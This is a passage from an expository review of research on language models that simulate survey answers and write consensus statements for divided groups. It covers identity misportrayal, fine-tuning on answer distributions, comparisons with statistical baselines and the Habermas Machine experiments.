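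#### Whose picture of the group?

A model's answer can also reflect what outsiders believe about a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, with 3,200 people, four models from 2023 and 16 identities, including women, Black men, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then checked which set the models' answers resembled more.

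One question was what it is like to have a given identity in American society. Six measures of similarity applied to four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border. The effect did not appear when the models judged whether a message was toxic, because naming an identity hardly changed their answers.

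Angelina Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training text, which rarely says who wrote it. The writer of a phrase such as "a blind person" is often not blind. Prompting with a name that suggests an identity, such as "Darnell Pierre", instead of the label "Black man" often brought answers closer to those of group members, but they still didn't fully match.

They also report that the models understated the variation within groups, and argue that training causes this by rewarding the most likely text. This explanation is weaker, because a model that predicts text scores best when it gives each answer a probability equal to its real frequency. If 30 per cent of a group holds a minority view, the ideal probability is 30 per cent. Grief-Albert and colleagues got varied answers from base models, which also suggests that much of the loss of variation happens in post-training.

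### How much the country's name contributes

If models rely on labels, some labels may matter much more than others. Chuyao Wang (2026) tested this in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* by adding and removing details from descriptions of European Social Survey participants. Wang used two small post-trained models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, to simulate answers to 42 questions across 30 countries, then calculated the correlation between the simulated and real national averages for each question.

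When the prompt gave Qwen only a person's gender, age and year of birth, the median correlation was −0.03, so the simulated averages did not reflect how countries actually ranked. Adding the country's name raised the median to 0.52, and giving the name alone produced the same result. A full description with 20 facts, including education, income and political leaning, produced a median of 0.44.

The extra facts changed the answers. Adding education, work and income made the ranking of countries slightly less accurate, so the model responded to these details but did not use them well. Giving the wrong country's name made the ranking less accurate than giving no name at all.

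Qwen got the ranking of countries partly right, but its national averages were only about a quarter as far apart as the real ones. Grief-Albert and colleagues found the opposite between American groups, whose differences post-trained models exaggerated. Within countries, the spread of Qwen's answers was about 0.6 times the real spread, and nearly all of it was random, changing from run to run instead of following the details of each person. The correlation between simulated and real individuals in the same country was about 0.03, compared with 0.21 for a simple statistical formula using five demographic facts. Asking Qwen to predict the person's answer instead of answering as the person made no difference to this, so the advantage of forecasting prompts for countries may not extend to individuals, at least in small models.

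Some of the worst errors came from the answer scale. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, low numbers meant agreement, but the prompt gave only the range from 1 to 5. The correlation was −0.82, so the model ranked countries almost backwards. Labeling both ends of the scale in words largely removed such reversals on a set of 22 questions. Without those labels, a study could easily have concluded that the model was wrong about the countries themselves.

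Chuyao Wang also compared the model with averaging the survey results of a country's neighbours. Averaging ranked countries about as well as the model did when given the country's name. Its typical error was 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for the model. A researcher who already has data from nearby countries would do better to use that data than to ask the model.

The country's name may dominate a model's answer only when the description contains nothing more closely related to the question. Suchecki and Florès included each person's own values, as measured by Schwartz's questionnaire, in their descriptions. Those values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70 per cent in GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third in people's. The models tended to rely on whichever detail was closest in meaning to the question. When the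 researchers removed the most influential detail, the next one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

### Interviews instead of labels

Two people with the same age, income and nationality can hold opposite views, so a better simulation needs information about the individual. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults for interviews of about two hours with an AI interviewer. The interviewer asked about their life stories and views on social issues, and chose follow-up questions as it went. The participants also answered surveys and took part in experiments, then repeated both two weeks later.

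The latest version of the study varied the information it gave Claude Opus 5.5 about each participant and had the model predict that person's answers to General Social Survey questions. The researchers removed 27 questions that overlapped too closely with the interview. The last column below shows each accuracy figure divided by the participants' own consistency over two weeks.

| Information about the person | Correct answers | Relative to own consistency |
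|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest answer) | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

An earlier version, which used the older model GPT-4o, reached 85 per cent of people's own consistency with interviews. Such figures are less impressive than they seem, because always guessing the most common answer already reaches 75 per cent. It is more informative to compare how much of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency each method closes. Demographic details close about 5 per cent of the gap, interviews 50 per cent, and interviews combined with survey answers 67 per cent.

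Interviews and survey answers worked equally well, so the benefit seems to come from knowing what a person thinks rather than from the interview format. Interviews much shorter than two hours may be enough, since accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent when the researchers randomly deleted 80 per cent of each transcript.

The richer information also reduced the flattening. The spread ratio was 0.70 with demographic details alone and 0.87 with interviews and survey answers. The simulated people's attitudes became less predictable from their political ideology, though still more predictable than in reality. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.57 in the demographic simulations, 0.38 in the richer ones and 0.26 in reality.

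These gains did not extend to games where participants could win real money by cooperating or keeping money for themselves. No version of the simulation predicted these choices better than the average choice did. Suchecki and Florès also cite 19 studies by other researchers in which simulations based on detailed personal data had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the people they represented. The questions and measures differed, so that result does not contradict the survey gains, but it suggests that the gains may not carry over to other tasks. Several of the researchers behind the interview study have since co-founded companies that develop such simulations, or hold shares in them.

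An interview-based simulation also represents only one person, so to represent a group such as Jordanians or retired farmers, researchers would still have to find a suitable sample and interview each member. A model can then extend the results to questions nobody asked. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments.

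## Fine-tuning a model to reproduce a group's answers

Interviews are expensive, but polling organisations have already published how people in many different groups answered thousands of questions. Researchers fine-tune a model on these results, rather than rewording its prompt, until the probabilities it assigns to each answer resemble the survey's percentages.

### Training on percentages

Each training example consists of a group, a question and the group's answer distribution. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, built such a dataset from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. One entry asks how someone from Andorra would answer "How interested would you say you are in politics?" The four options run from "very interested" to "not at all interested", and the target is the real split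 among Andorrans, which was 15, 29, 28 and 28 per cent.

The model reads the prompt and computes a probability for each option's letter. A formula called the loss measures how far these probabilities are from the target. Training adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats the process with more examples. Most of these studies save computing power with low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

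The usual loss is cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −(sum over all options of the group's share × the natural logarithm of the model's probability)

Suppose 60 per cent of a group say yes to lower speed limits and 40 per cent say no. If the model gives "yes" probability q, the loss is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). Its slope is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero only when q is 0.6. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the group's shares.

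| Model's probability of "yes" | Cross-entropy | Chance of guessing a random member's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.673 | 52% |
| 70% | 0.696 | 54% |
| 90% | 0.984 | 58% |
| 99% | 1.848 | 59.8% |
| 100% | infinite | 60% |

The last column shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. A model guessing individual members' answers is most accurate when it always says yes, which leaves out the minority's answers entirely. A model that draws its answers from exactly the right probabilities is correct only 52 per cent of the time.

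Researchers can also train on individual answers. If 60 people answer yes and 40 answer no, the average loss is the same as when training on the percentages, so the probability of yes that minimizes it is still 60 per cent. But if researchers keep only each group's most common answer, as some earlier work did, that probability becomes 100 per cent.

The difficulty of the test depends on what researchers keep out of training. Predicting how new respondents from the same groups answer the same questions is easiest, because the training data already contains roughly the right percentages. For a held-out question, the model has to infer the percentages from the group's answers to other questions. Held-out groups and surveys from other organisations test whether the training generalises beyond its own data.

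### New questions, groups and countries

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) trained four base models on SubPOP, a dataset of how 22 groups, such as people living in the South, answered 3,229 American Trends Panel questions. The dataset contains about 70,000 pairs of group and question. The paper tested the models on about 500 OpinionQA questions from polls left out of training, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the groups' real answers.

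| Model | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, fine-tuned | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

An even split across the options would give a distance of 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey, so prompting Llama-2-7B produced almost no improvement on that. Fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32 to 42 per cent compared with the best prompt. The paper's headline figure of 46 per cent is higher than these results imply. The remaining distances were about three times the roughly 0.03 that sampling error alone would produce.

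The gains extended to age groups, which were missing from the training data. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B closed about 45 per cent of the gap between prompting and the sampling-error floor for these groups, compared with an average of about 47 per cent for the 22 training groups.

A model could improve in this way by learning what survey answers usually look like, without learning anything about particular groups. To check this, Suh and colleagues gave the model one education level and compared its answers with those of people at another. The fine-tuned model's answers matched less closely as the two levels got further apart, and real groups differ in the same way. The base model's answers did not show this pattern.

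Cao and colleagues measured how much of the improvement depended on the group. They fine-tuned seven models on answers from 46 countries, then tested them with either the right country in the prompt or a random wrong one. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers had an average similarity of 0.613 to the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.823 with the right country and 0.786 with a wrong one, so about four-fifths of the gain did not depend on naming the right country in the prompt. Across the seven models, this share ranged from about half to nine-tenths.

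Llama 3 8B Instruct handled new countries better than new questions. For African countries, all absent from training, the similarity between its predictions and people's answers was 0.88 on questions it had trained on and 0.78 on new ones. Three other models showed the same pattern, but the three based on DeepSeek-R1 did not. Fine-tuning also improved predictions on Pew's Global Attitudes survey, which was entirely new to the models. However, all the models' predictions varied less between countries than people's answers did, and Cao and colleagues advise against using any of them to simulate surveys yet.

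Some of the improvement can come from making a model less certain. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a small model with 1 billion parameters on OpinionQA, which reduced its average Wasserstein distance on held-out questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Rescaling all the original model's probabilities with one fixed setting reduced the distance to 0.17, more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

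Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time. Training on nearly any single topic improved the model's answers on every other topic, and some of the largest gains were between related subjects, such as from politics to trust in institutions.

The training also affected unrelated abilities. After fine-tuning on OpinionQA, the model did worse on most of a sample of 15 subjects from a general-knowledge exam, possibly because both tasks use lettered options. Jo also trained a version on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*. That version did better on the exam but cut off about a third of its short stories before the end, and often told the first half of a joke without the punchline. Larger models may be less affected, but a developer who wants one model to both simulate surveys and serve as a general assistant would need to check for such effects.

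SOCRATES, a model that Kolluri and colleagues introduced in 2025, learned from individual answers instead of group percentages. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) reports that the training data contained 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. On studies it had not seen, SOCRATES made predictions that were 26 per cent closer to people's answers than the base model's. This comparison shows that the training helped, but not whether a simpler method would have done as well.

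Training a model on a few groups it represents badly can make it worse for others. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned the Polish model in their audit on the five demographic profiles it matched worst, using fewer than 1,200 examples. Its error fell by 16.8 per cent and all five profiles improved. The worst-matched profiles were of older Americans before training and of older Chinese people afterwards.

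### Does fine-tuning erase disagreement?

Two papers from September 2026 reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether fine-tuned models preserve a population's disagreement. Ziaei found that fine-tuning made answers more accurate but too uniform. Skobelev, Fithian and Han found in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that enough training data brought disagreement among a model's answers close to the human level.

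Ziaei used World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries. Each prompt described one respondent in about 60 words, covering age, gender, religion, trust in others and position on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The models trained on answers to 15 questions and then predicted the respondents' answers to six others.

General post-training had already removed much of the spread. Llama 3.1 70B, a base model, had a spread ratio of 1.22, meaning its answers varied too much. After the first stage of post-training, in which it learned to imitate example replies, the ratio was 0.59, while accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. The base model's ratio was about the same for five Western countries as for the other seven, but after that stage it was 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others.

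Ziaei then used the survey to fine-tune Tulu 3 70B-DPO, a version of this model that had completed two of the three stages of post-training. Accuracy rose from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent, the best of any model tested, though always giving each question's most common answer would have scored 52.6 per cent. The spread ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. The ratio was between 0.70 and 0.87 in the Western countries, 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria. Overall, the model's answers still moved closer to the real distributions because their averages improved, and the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.69 to 0.55.

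Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller post-trained models on the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. They measured disagreement by the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers are the same:

collision probability = sum of the squared shares of all options

If a group splits 60/40 on a question, the chance that two answers drawn at random match is 0.36 + 0.16, or 0.52. For a model that answers 90/10, the chance is 0.82. The ratio of the model's figure to the group's is 1.58, and a ratio above 1 means the model shows too little disagreement. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio was between 0.9 and 1.1 for every model on every survey.

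Smaller amounts of data sometimes made things worse. One model started with a ratio of 0.99 on the General Social Survey and rose to 2.22 before recovering. Noise is one possible reason. Suppose two models train on different small samples of the 60/40 group, and one learns 80/20 while the other learns 40/60. Their average is right, but their collision probabilities are 0.68 and 0.52, which average 0.60 instead of the group's 0.52. Skobelev and colleagues show that such noise always adds to the expected collision probability, although other errors can outweigh it.

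A model that answered 40/60 instead of 60/40 would also have a ratio of exactly 1, so the researchers measured total variation distance as well. The median distance fell from 0.32–0.76, depending on the model and survey, to 0.06–0.11.

They also proved a limit on how wrong a model's level of disagreement can be:

difference in collision probability ≤ √(model's cross-entropy − lowest possible cross-entropy)

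The proof treats two independent answers as a pair. The probability that the two answers match can't differ between the model and the group by more than the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits this distance to the square root of half the excess cross-entropy for pairs. A pair has twice the excess of a single answer, so the limit is the square root of the excess for a single answer. For the model that answers 90/10, the excess is 0.984 − 0.673, or 0.311, and its square root is 0.56. The actual difference in the probability of a match is 0.30, which is within the limit.

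A model that gets close enough to the lowest possible cross-entropy on a question must therefore show about the right amount of disagreement on it. The theorem doesn't imply that training on some questions will bring the model close to that minimum on others.

#### What explains the different results

The studies used different training objectives. Ziaei's most accurate model learned by direct preference optimisation from pairs that ranked a respondent's real answer above a different answer from someone else. If a group splits 60/40 between yes and no, the score gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.405. Ziaei set the penalty strength τ to 0.05, so the exact solution described earlier would multiply the model's starting odds of yes by e^(gap/τ), or about 3,300. A model that started at even odds would then answer yes 99.97 per cent of the time.

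In practice, training may stop well short of the exact solution, but more data of the same kind would not remove the problem, because the objective rewards near-unanimity. Skobelev and colleagues argue more generally that preference training can leave a gap that no amount of data closes, though they don't test whether it does. They trained their own models with cross-entropy, for which the best possible answer is 60 per cent.

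How each study read the models' answers also matters. Ziaei mainly used greedy decoding, in which the model always gives its most probable answer. Skobelev and colleagues used the exact probability of every option. Under greedy decoding, a model that has perfectly learned a 60/40 split between yes and no will say yes every time, so its answers will have zero spread even though its probabilities are right.

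When Ziaei sampled from the preference-trained model's probabilities instead of using greedy decoding, only 3.7 per cent of its answers changed and the spread ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. Greedy decoding therefore does not explain the model's result. If its confidence had matched its 57.9 per cent accuracy, about 42 per cent of its answers would have changed, so its probabilities were far too one-sided. This is consistent with the calculation for preference training.

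Results differed for a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, which Ziaei trained with cross-entropy. Its accuracy rose from 38.4 to 52.9 per cent, and its spread ratio fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. Ziaei did not repeat this test with sampling, so the model's probabilities may have contained more disagreement than its greedy answers showed. Cross-entropy is lowest when a model reproduces the whole distribution of answers among people with the same description. Squared error pushes a model towards their average answer, but Ziaei attributes this effect to cross-entropy.

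Greedy decoding may also account for part of the Nigerian result. Ziaei calculated that a model giving each Nigerian respondent the average answer of people with the same description would have a spread ratio of 0.31, well above the 0.11 observed. But the most common answer can vary less than the average. If the share saying yes ranges from 55 to 80 per cent across subgroups, the averages differ but the most common answer is always yes. On whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents. That was also the most common answer overall, even though Kenyans averaged 3.44 on the ten-point scale.

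The tests also differed in difficulty. Ziaei's six questions were new to the model, while Skobelev and colleagues tested on the questions they had trained on. When they checked respondents whose answers they had kept out of training, typical ratios stayed between 1.01 and 1.05. That rules out the model having merely memorised particular people's answers, but it is little evidence of how the model would do on new questions. Suh and colleagues' results suggest that substantial error remains on new questions even with cross-entropy and exact probabilities, though they don't report how much of it comes from lost disagreement.

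The training objective best explains the extreme loss of spread in Ziaei's most accurate model. It is still unknown how much disagreement a model trained with cross-entropy would preserve on new questions. Researchers could test this directly by training a model with cross-entropy on Ziaei's 15 questions and reading its exact probabilities on the other six.

Rewarding a model for matching the distribution does not necessarily help. In another experiment, Ziaei rewarded each answer in proportion to how common it was among real respondents. If 60% of respondents said yes and 40% said no, yes would earn 1 point and no would earn 0.67. A model that answered in those proportions would average 0.87 points, while one that always said yes would average 1. As expected, the spread ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

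### Comparisons with simple statistics

Most of these studies compare fine-tuned models with other language models or with simple guesses. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) adds a stronger comparison, with a statistical formula that uses a group's past answers. Imam founded the company that sells the system described in the paper. The company has not released the model's weights or training data, and the paper does not name the public sources of that data, so outsiders can't reproduce the results exactly.

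The model was trained on more than 12 million published answer distributions for groups in about 40 European countries. It receives the national result for a question and predicts how a group's result differs from it. If 50 per cent of a country supports lower speed limits, for example, the model might predict 54 per cent among women. This is an easier task than the one Suh and colleagues set, because the national result already gives the model a rough answer.

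The statistical formula also starts from the national result. It then adds the group's typical departure from that result on earlier questions with the same answer format, whatever the new question's topic. The average total variation distances on 278 held-out questions were as follows.

| Method | Distance from the group's real answers |
|---|---|
| National result alone | 0.0556 |
| National result plus the group's last published departure | 0.0554 |
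| Statistical formula | 0.0509 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.0449 |

The fine-tuned model's error was 12 per cent lower than the formula's, which means it placed about six more answers in every thousand correctly. It beat the formula on 168 of the 278 questions, almost all of which came from survey series that also appeared in its training data.

The model lost this advantage on all four sources outside the main training series, where its average error was higher than that of the national result alone. In a study of attitudes to migration, the distances were 0.051 for the model and 0.042 for the national result. Imam proposes a safeguard that falls back on the national result when the model's adjustments look unreliable, but tested it only with an earlier version of the model. The safeguard also needs some past answers from each survey.

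General-purpose models did better on new questions. Given the same information, Claude Opus 5 had an average distance of 0.037 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.033, compared with 0.047 for the fine-tuned model. Imam acknowledges that most of the test surveys took place before the release of the system's base model, so that model's original training data may have included their results. The same could be true of the Claude models.

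Imam also tested 2,145 distributions from surveys conducted after the underlying model's release. Most of the questions repeated ones from earlier years. The fine-tuned model again beat the statistical formula, scoring 0.046 against 0.050 (lower is better), but taking the group's last published difference from the national result and adding it to the new national result scored 0.041. When a survey repeats an old question, the group's previous answer is a better starting point than this model's prediction. The Claude models did slightly better than both methods, at 0.037 to 0.039.

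### Using predictions to supplement a survey

A biased prediction can still be useful if researchers also interview real people. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, combine a survey with a much larger file, such as census data, that records people's age, education and income but not their opinions. A model predicts an answer for everyone in both sources, and the survey then corrects the predictions:

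estimate = average prediction in the large file + average of (real answer − predicted answer) in the survey

Suppose the model predicts that lower speed limits have the support of 50 per cent of people in the large file and 52 per cent of the survey's respondents. If 60 per cent of the respondents support them, the model's prediction for that group is 8 points too low. Adding 8 points to the 50 per cent predicted for the large file gives an estimate of 58 per cent. This is lower than the survey's 60 per cent because the sample happened to include slightly too many people of the kinds likely to support lower limits.

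If the model made every prediction 10 points lower, the first term would fall by 10 and the correction would rise by 10, leaving the estimate unchanged. Bias therefore cancels out, provided the file and the survey represent the same population. The benefit comes from precision, since the survey only has to measure the variation that the model fails to predict. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variation in people's answers, the effective sample size is approximately

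effective sample size = number of respondents / (1 − R²)

An R² of 0.10, which would be poor for predicting individuals, makes a survey as precise as one with 11 per cent more respondents.

Wei and Zhu tested this on 37 opinion questions from the 2022 General Social Survey and 46 health questions from another American survey. Ordinary statistical learning methods, trained on earlier years of the same surveys, raised the effective sample size by an average of 7.5 per cent for opinions and 12.2 per cent for health. The best language models raised it by 2.8 per cent for opinions and 2.6 per cent for health. The General Social Survey had 3,544 respondents, so the statistical methods added the equivalent of about 270 interviews and the language model about 100.

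The gains varied by question. They reached 21 to 23 per cent for some items in the General Social Survey, including one on legalising marijuana, but were small for many social and political attitudes because age, education and income barely predict them. Gains were also usually smaller when the researchers estimated how an answer relates to a trait such as education than when they estimated the population's average answer.

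Language models may be more useful for a question nobody has asked before, because the statistical methods need past answers to learn from. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at 0.44 with the real answers. A statistical model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people, 0.46 after 1,000 and 0.49 after 5,000. A language model could therefore help with a new survey until interviewers had collected roughly a thousand answers. It would not correct for people who refuse to take part, because the correction relies on the answers of those who agreed.

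## Experiments in which a model writes a statement for a divided group

Bakker and colleagues used predictions of people's opinions to help divided groups agree. For three participants who disagreed about speed limits, the model wrote a statement saying that the current limits were appropriate but needed stricter enforcement near schools and in other places with many pedestrians. The statement did not adopt the lower limits that one participant wanted, but it included the argument about pollution by calling for more education about how fast driving affects pollution and fuel use.

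In all, 3,211 people in the UK took part, in 746 groups of four or five. The researchers wrote 152 questions and used Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, to generate 3,500 more like them. They checked each of these and kept 2,922. The questions they removed included those that seemed likely to provoke extremist views, so the results may not extend to the most bitter disagreements.

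Participants had five minutes to write an opinion on each question. They then rated each candidate statement from 1 to 7, once for agreement and once for quality, and later rated them all again in a new order. The researchers discarded the ratings of about a third of participants because their first and second ratings differed too much.

### Choosing one statement from sixteen

The system has two parts, both fine-tuned from Chinchilla. The first reads the question and the group's opinions and writes candidate statements. The researchers had no human-written consensus statements to train this part on, so they prompted Chinchilla to write some and fine-tuned this part on those that participants rated highly for quality. They ignored the agreement ratings at this stage because they wanted the model to keep writing statements that took different sides.

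The second part, the reward model that takes one person's opinion as input at a time, was trained on 10,434 pairs of statements. In each pair, a participant had rated one statement more than a point higher than the other.

For a new group, the first model writes 16 statements and the reward model scores each one for every member. A social welfare function then combines the members' scores, and the group sees the statement with the highest result. Bakker and colleagues used this family of functions:

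group score = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the scores of the n members, and α sets how much extra weight the least satisfied members get. When α is 0, the group score is the mean, which economists call the utilitarian rule. In the limit as α grows, only the lowest score matters. This rule is named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging a society by how its worst-off members fare. When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so it is replaced by the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores.

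Suppose three people would score statement A at 7, 7 and 2, and statement B at 5, 5 and 4.

| Rule | Statement A | Statement B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (α = 0) | 5.33 | 4.67 | A |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 4.61 | 4.64 | B |
| α = 2 | 3.82 | 4.62 | B |
| Minimum (α infinite) | 2 | 4 | B |

A statement that makes two members very happy and one unhappy can score well by the mean but not by the minimum, which counts only the least happy member. Bakker and colleagues used the mean in their main tests.

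### How participants rated the statements

In one experiment, participants rated three of the model's statements alongside the anonymous opinions of the other three people in their group. They preferred the best statement to the best opinion 65 per cent of the time. On topics absent from training, the figure was 59.5 per cent.

The comparison with participants' own opinions is fairly easy to win, because participants wrote them to say what they thought, not to persuade others. Comparisons with other versions of the model are more informative. The full system beat Chinchilla with a simple prompt in about 80 per cent of rounds. A version with only 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the data gathered with the larger model, also beat the prompted Chinchilla about three-quarters of the time, so training for the task mattered more than size.

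In about half the rounds, the group started out divided on the blunt version of the question. In 40.8 per cent of these divisive rounds, at least one of the system's two statements won everyone's agreement. Prompting Chinchilla without any examples achieved this in 33.8 per cent, so most of the unanimity did not require special training. Some of it also arose because the statements were paragraphs, which can include reservations that are missing from a blunt position like "We should lower the speed limit on roads". The researchers' formula also leaves out neutral ratings, so a statement with three supporters and one undecided member could count as unanimous.

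A statement can do well with a group without being a compromise. When one group discussed whether to ban smoking in the home, three of the four members opposed a ban. The full system wrote a statement supporting a ban in public places but not in homes, which the members rated 5, 7, 3 and 7. A version that wrote a single statement, with no selection step, suggested a ban only in homes with children, and the members rated that statement 4, 6, 2 and 4. Even the member who wanted a full ban rated this apparent compromise lower than the statement that matched the majority's position.

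The system could also succeed by copying. On whether the government should subsidise house prices, its statement began with "We believe" and copied the rest word for word from one participant's opinion, including the word "I". The researchers picked this example at random from the divisive rounds. Copying cannot explain the overall results, because a copied opinion would only tie with the original. But the example shows that a text can score well as a consensus without combining anyone's views.

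#### Leaving people out

Bakker and colleagues tested whether people's agreement with a statement depended on their group's opinions, or whether they would like any sensible, well-written paragraph. They generated some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling anyone. The people whose opinions they had left out agreed with these statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the 7-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Ratings of quality differed by only 0.10, which could be chance. The statements therefore depended on the particular opinions used to generate them. The effect may look small because a person left out often agreed with someone who was included, and in about half the rounds the whole group was on the same side.

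#### Why the welfare function made no difference

People's ratings did not differ reliably between statements chosen by the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum. In the one comparison that stood out, the lowest rating in the group was higher for statements chosen by the mean than for statements chosen to maximise that lowest rating. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the mean already favours statements that please the least satisfied member, so the rules tend to pick similar statements.

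Another possible reason is that the reward model was trained only on which of two statements the same person preferred. Such data don't show how one person's scores compare with another's. In the example above, adding 4 to both of the third person's scores would leave that person's preference for B unchanged, and the model would fit the training data equally well. The scores would then be 7, 7 and 6 for A, and 5, 5 and 8 for B. A would still have the higher mean, but it would now have the higher minimum too. A rule based on the minimum therefore depends on a comparison between people that can't be determined from the training data.

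The experiment has other limits. Chinchilla could process only a handful of opinions at once, which is partly why the groups were so small. All the participants were UK residents recruited through a crowd-work site, and Bakker and colleagues suspect they were more alike than people in the wider population.

### The Habermas Machine

Members of the same team developed the method further in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). They again built their system from Chinchilla, and named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The researchers recruited 5,734 people in the UK across all their experiments.

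The main change for participants was that they could object. Each person wrote an opinion privately, and the group ranked several statements from the system. Everyone then critiqued the top-ranked statement, the system used the critiques to write revised statements, and the group ranked those too. Participants then chose between the top-ranked initial statement and the top-ranked revision. Each question took about 15 minutes, and group members never spoke to one another.

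The other change was that the system chose among its drafts by simulated election instead of by averaging scores. It used the reward model to predict how each member would rank the drafts, then applied a voting rule called the Schulze method. This rule compares drafts two at a time and counts how many members prefer each. A draft that beats every other draft wins. If there is no such draft, the method compares the sizes of the majorities to decide.

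This rule stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose six of ten people prefer a compromise and four prefer a one-sided statement. If the system writes two versions of the compromise and each person votes for one favourite, the six votes for the compromise could split three and three, and the one-sided statement would win with four. In head-to-head comparisons, each version of the compromise beats the one-sided statement by six to four. Rankings also avoid the assumption that one person's scores can be compared with another's, which Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call questionable in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

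#### Against human mediators

For a stronger human comparison, the researchers randomly chose one person in each of 75 six-person groups to be a mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the Habermas Machine's. The groups still preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with the mediators' 105, but people agreed with them more even after the researchers adjusted for length.

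This answers the main objection to the earlier comparison, because the mediators were trying to find agreement. However, they were not professionals, and neither they nor the system received critiques in this test. When 155 outsiders judged the statements, they considered the system's clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

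Participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the first one in 64 to 68 per cent of choices, depending on the sample. In a further experiment, 245 people wrote critiques and then ranked revisions that used them above statements that ignored them, which suggests that people did not prefer the revisions only because they had put more work into them.

#### Whether people moved closer together

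Before and after each session, participants said whether they agreed with a blunt position on each question. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on the two sides, so a four-to-one split scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. The score rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves it by 40, so this is roughly equivalent to one member switching in every fifth group. Because many groups were already close to unanimity, the share that reached it rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent in the first sample.

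In a control experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change. Human mediators' statements seem to have had an effect similar to the system's in rounds where the group preferred them. The convergence may therefore come from reading a good joint statement, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Most of these participants came from a crowd-work site, but the researchers also recruited a group of 200 people that matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The 200 met online for three weekly sessions as a virtual citizens' assembly, without the expert testimony that such assemblies normally hear. Opinions moved in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions.

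| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was fairly strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit did not move at all.

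### What happens to the minority

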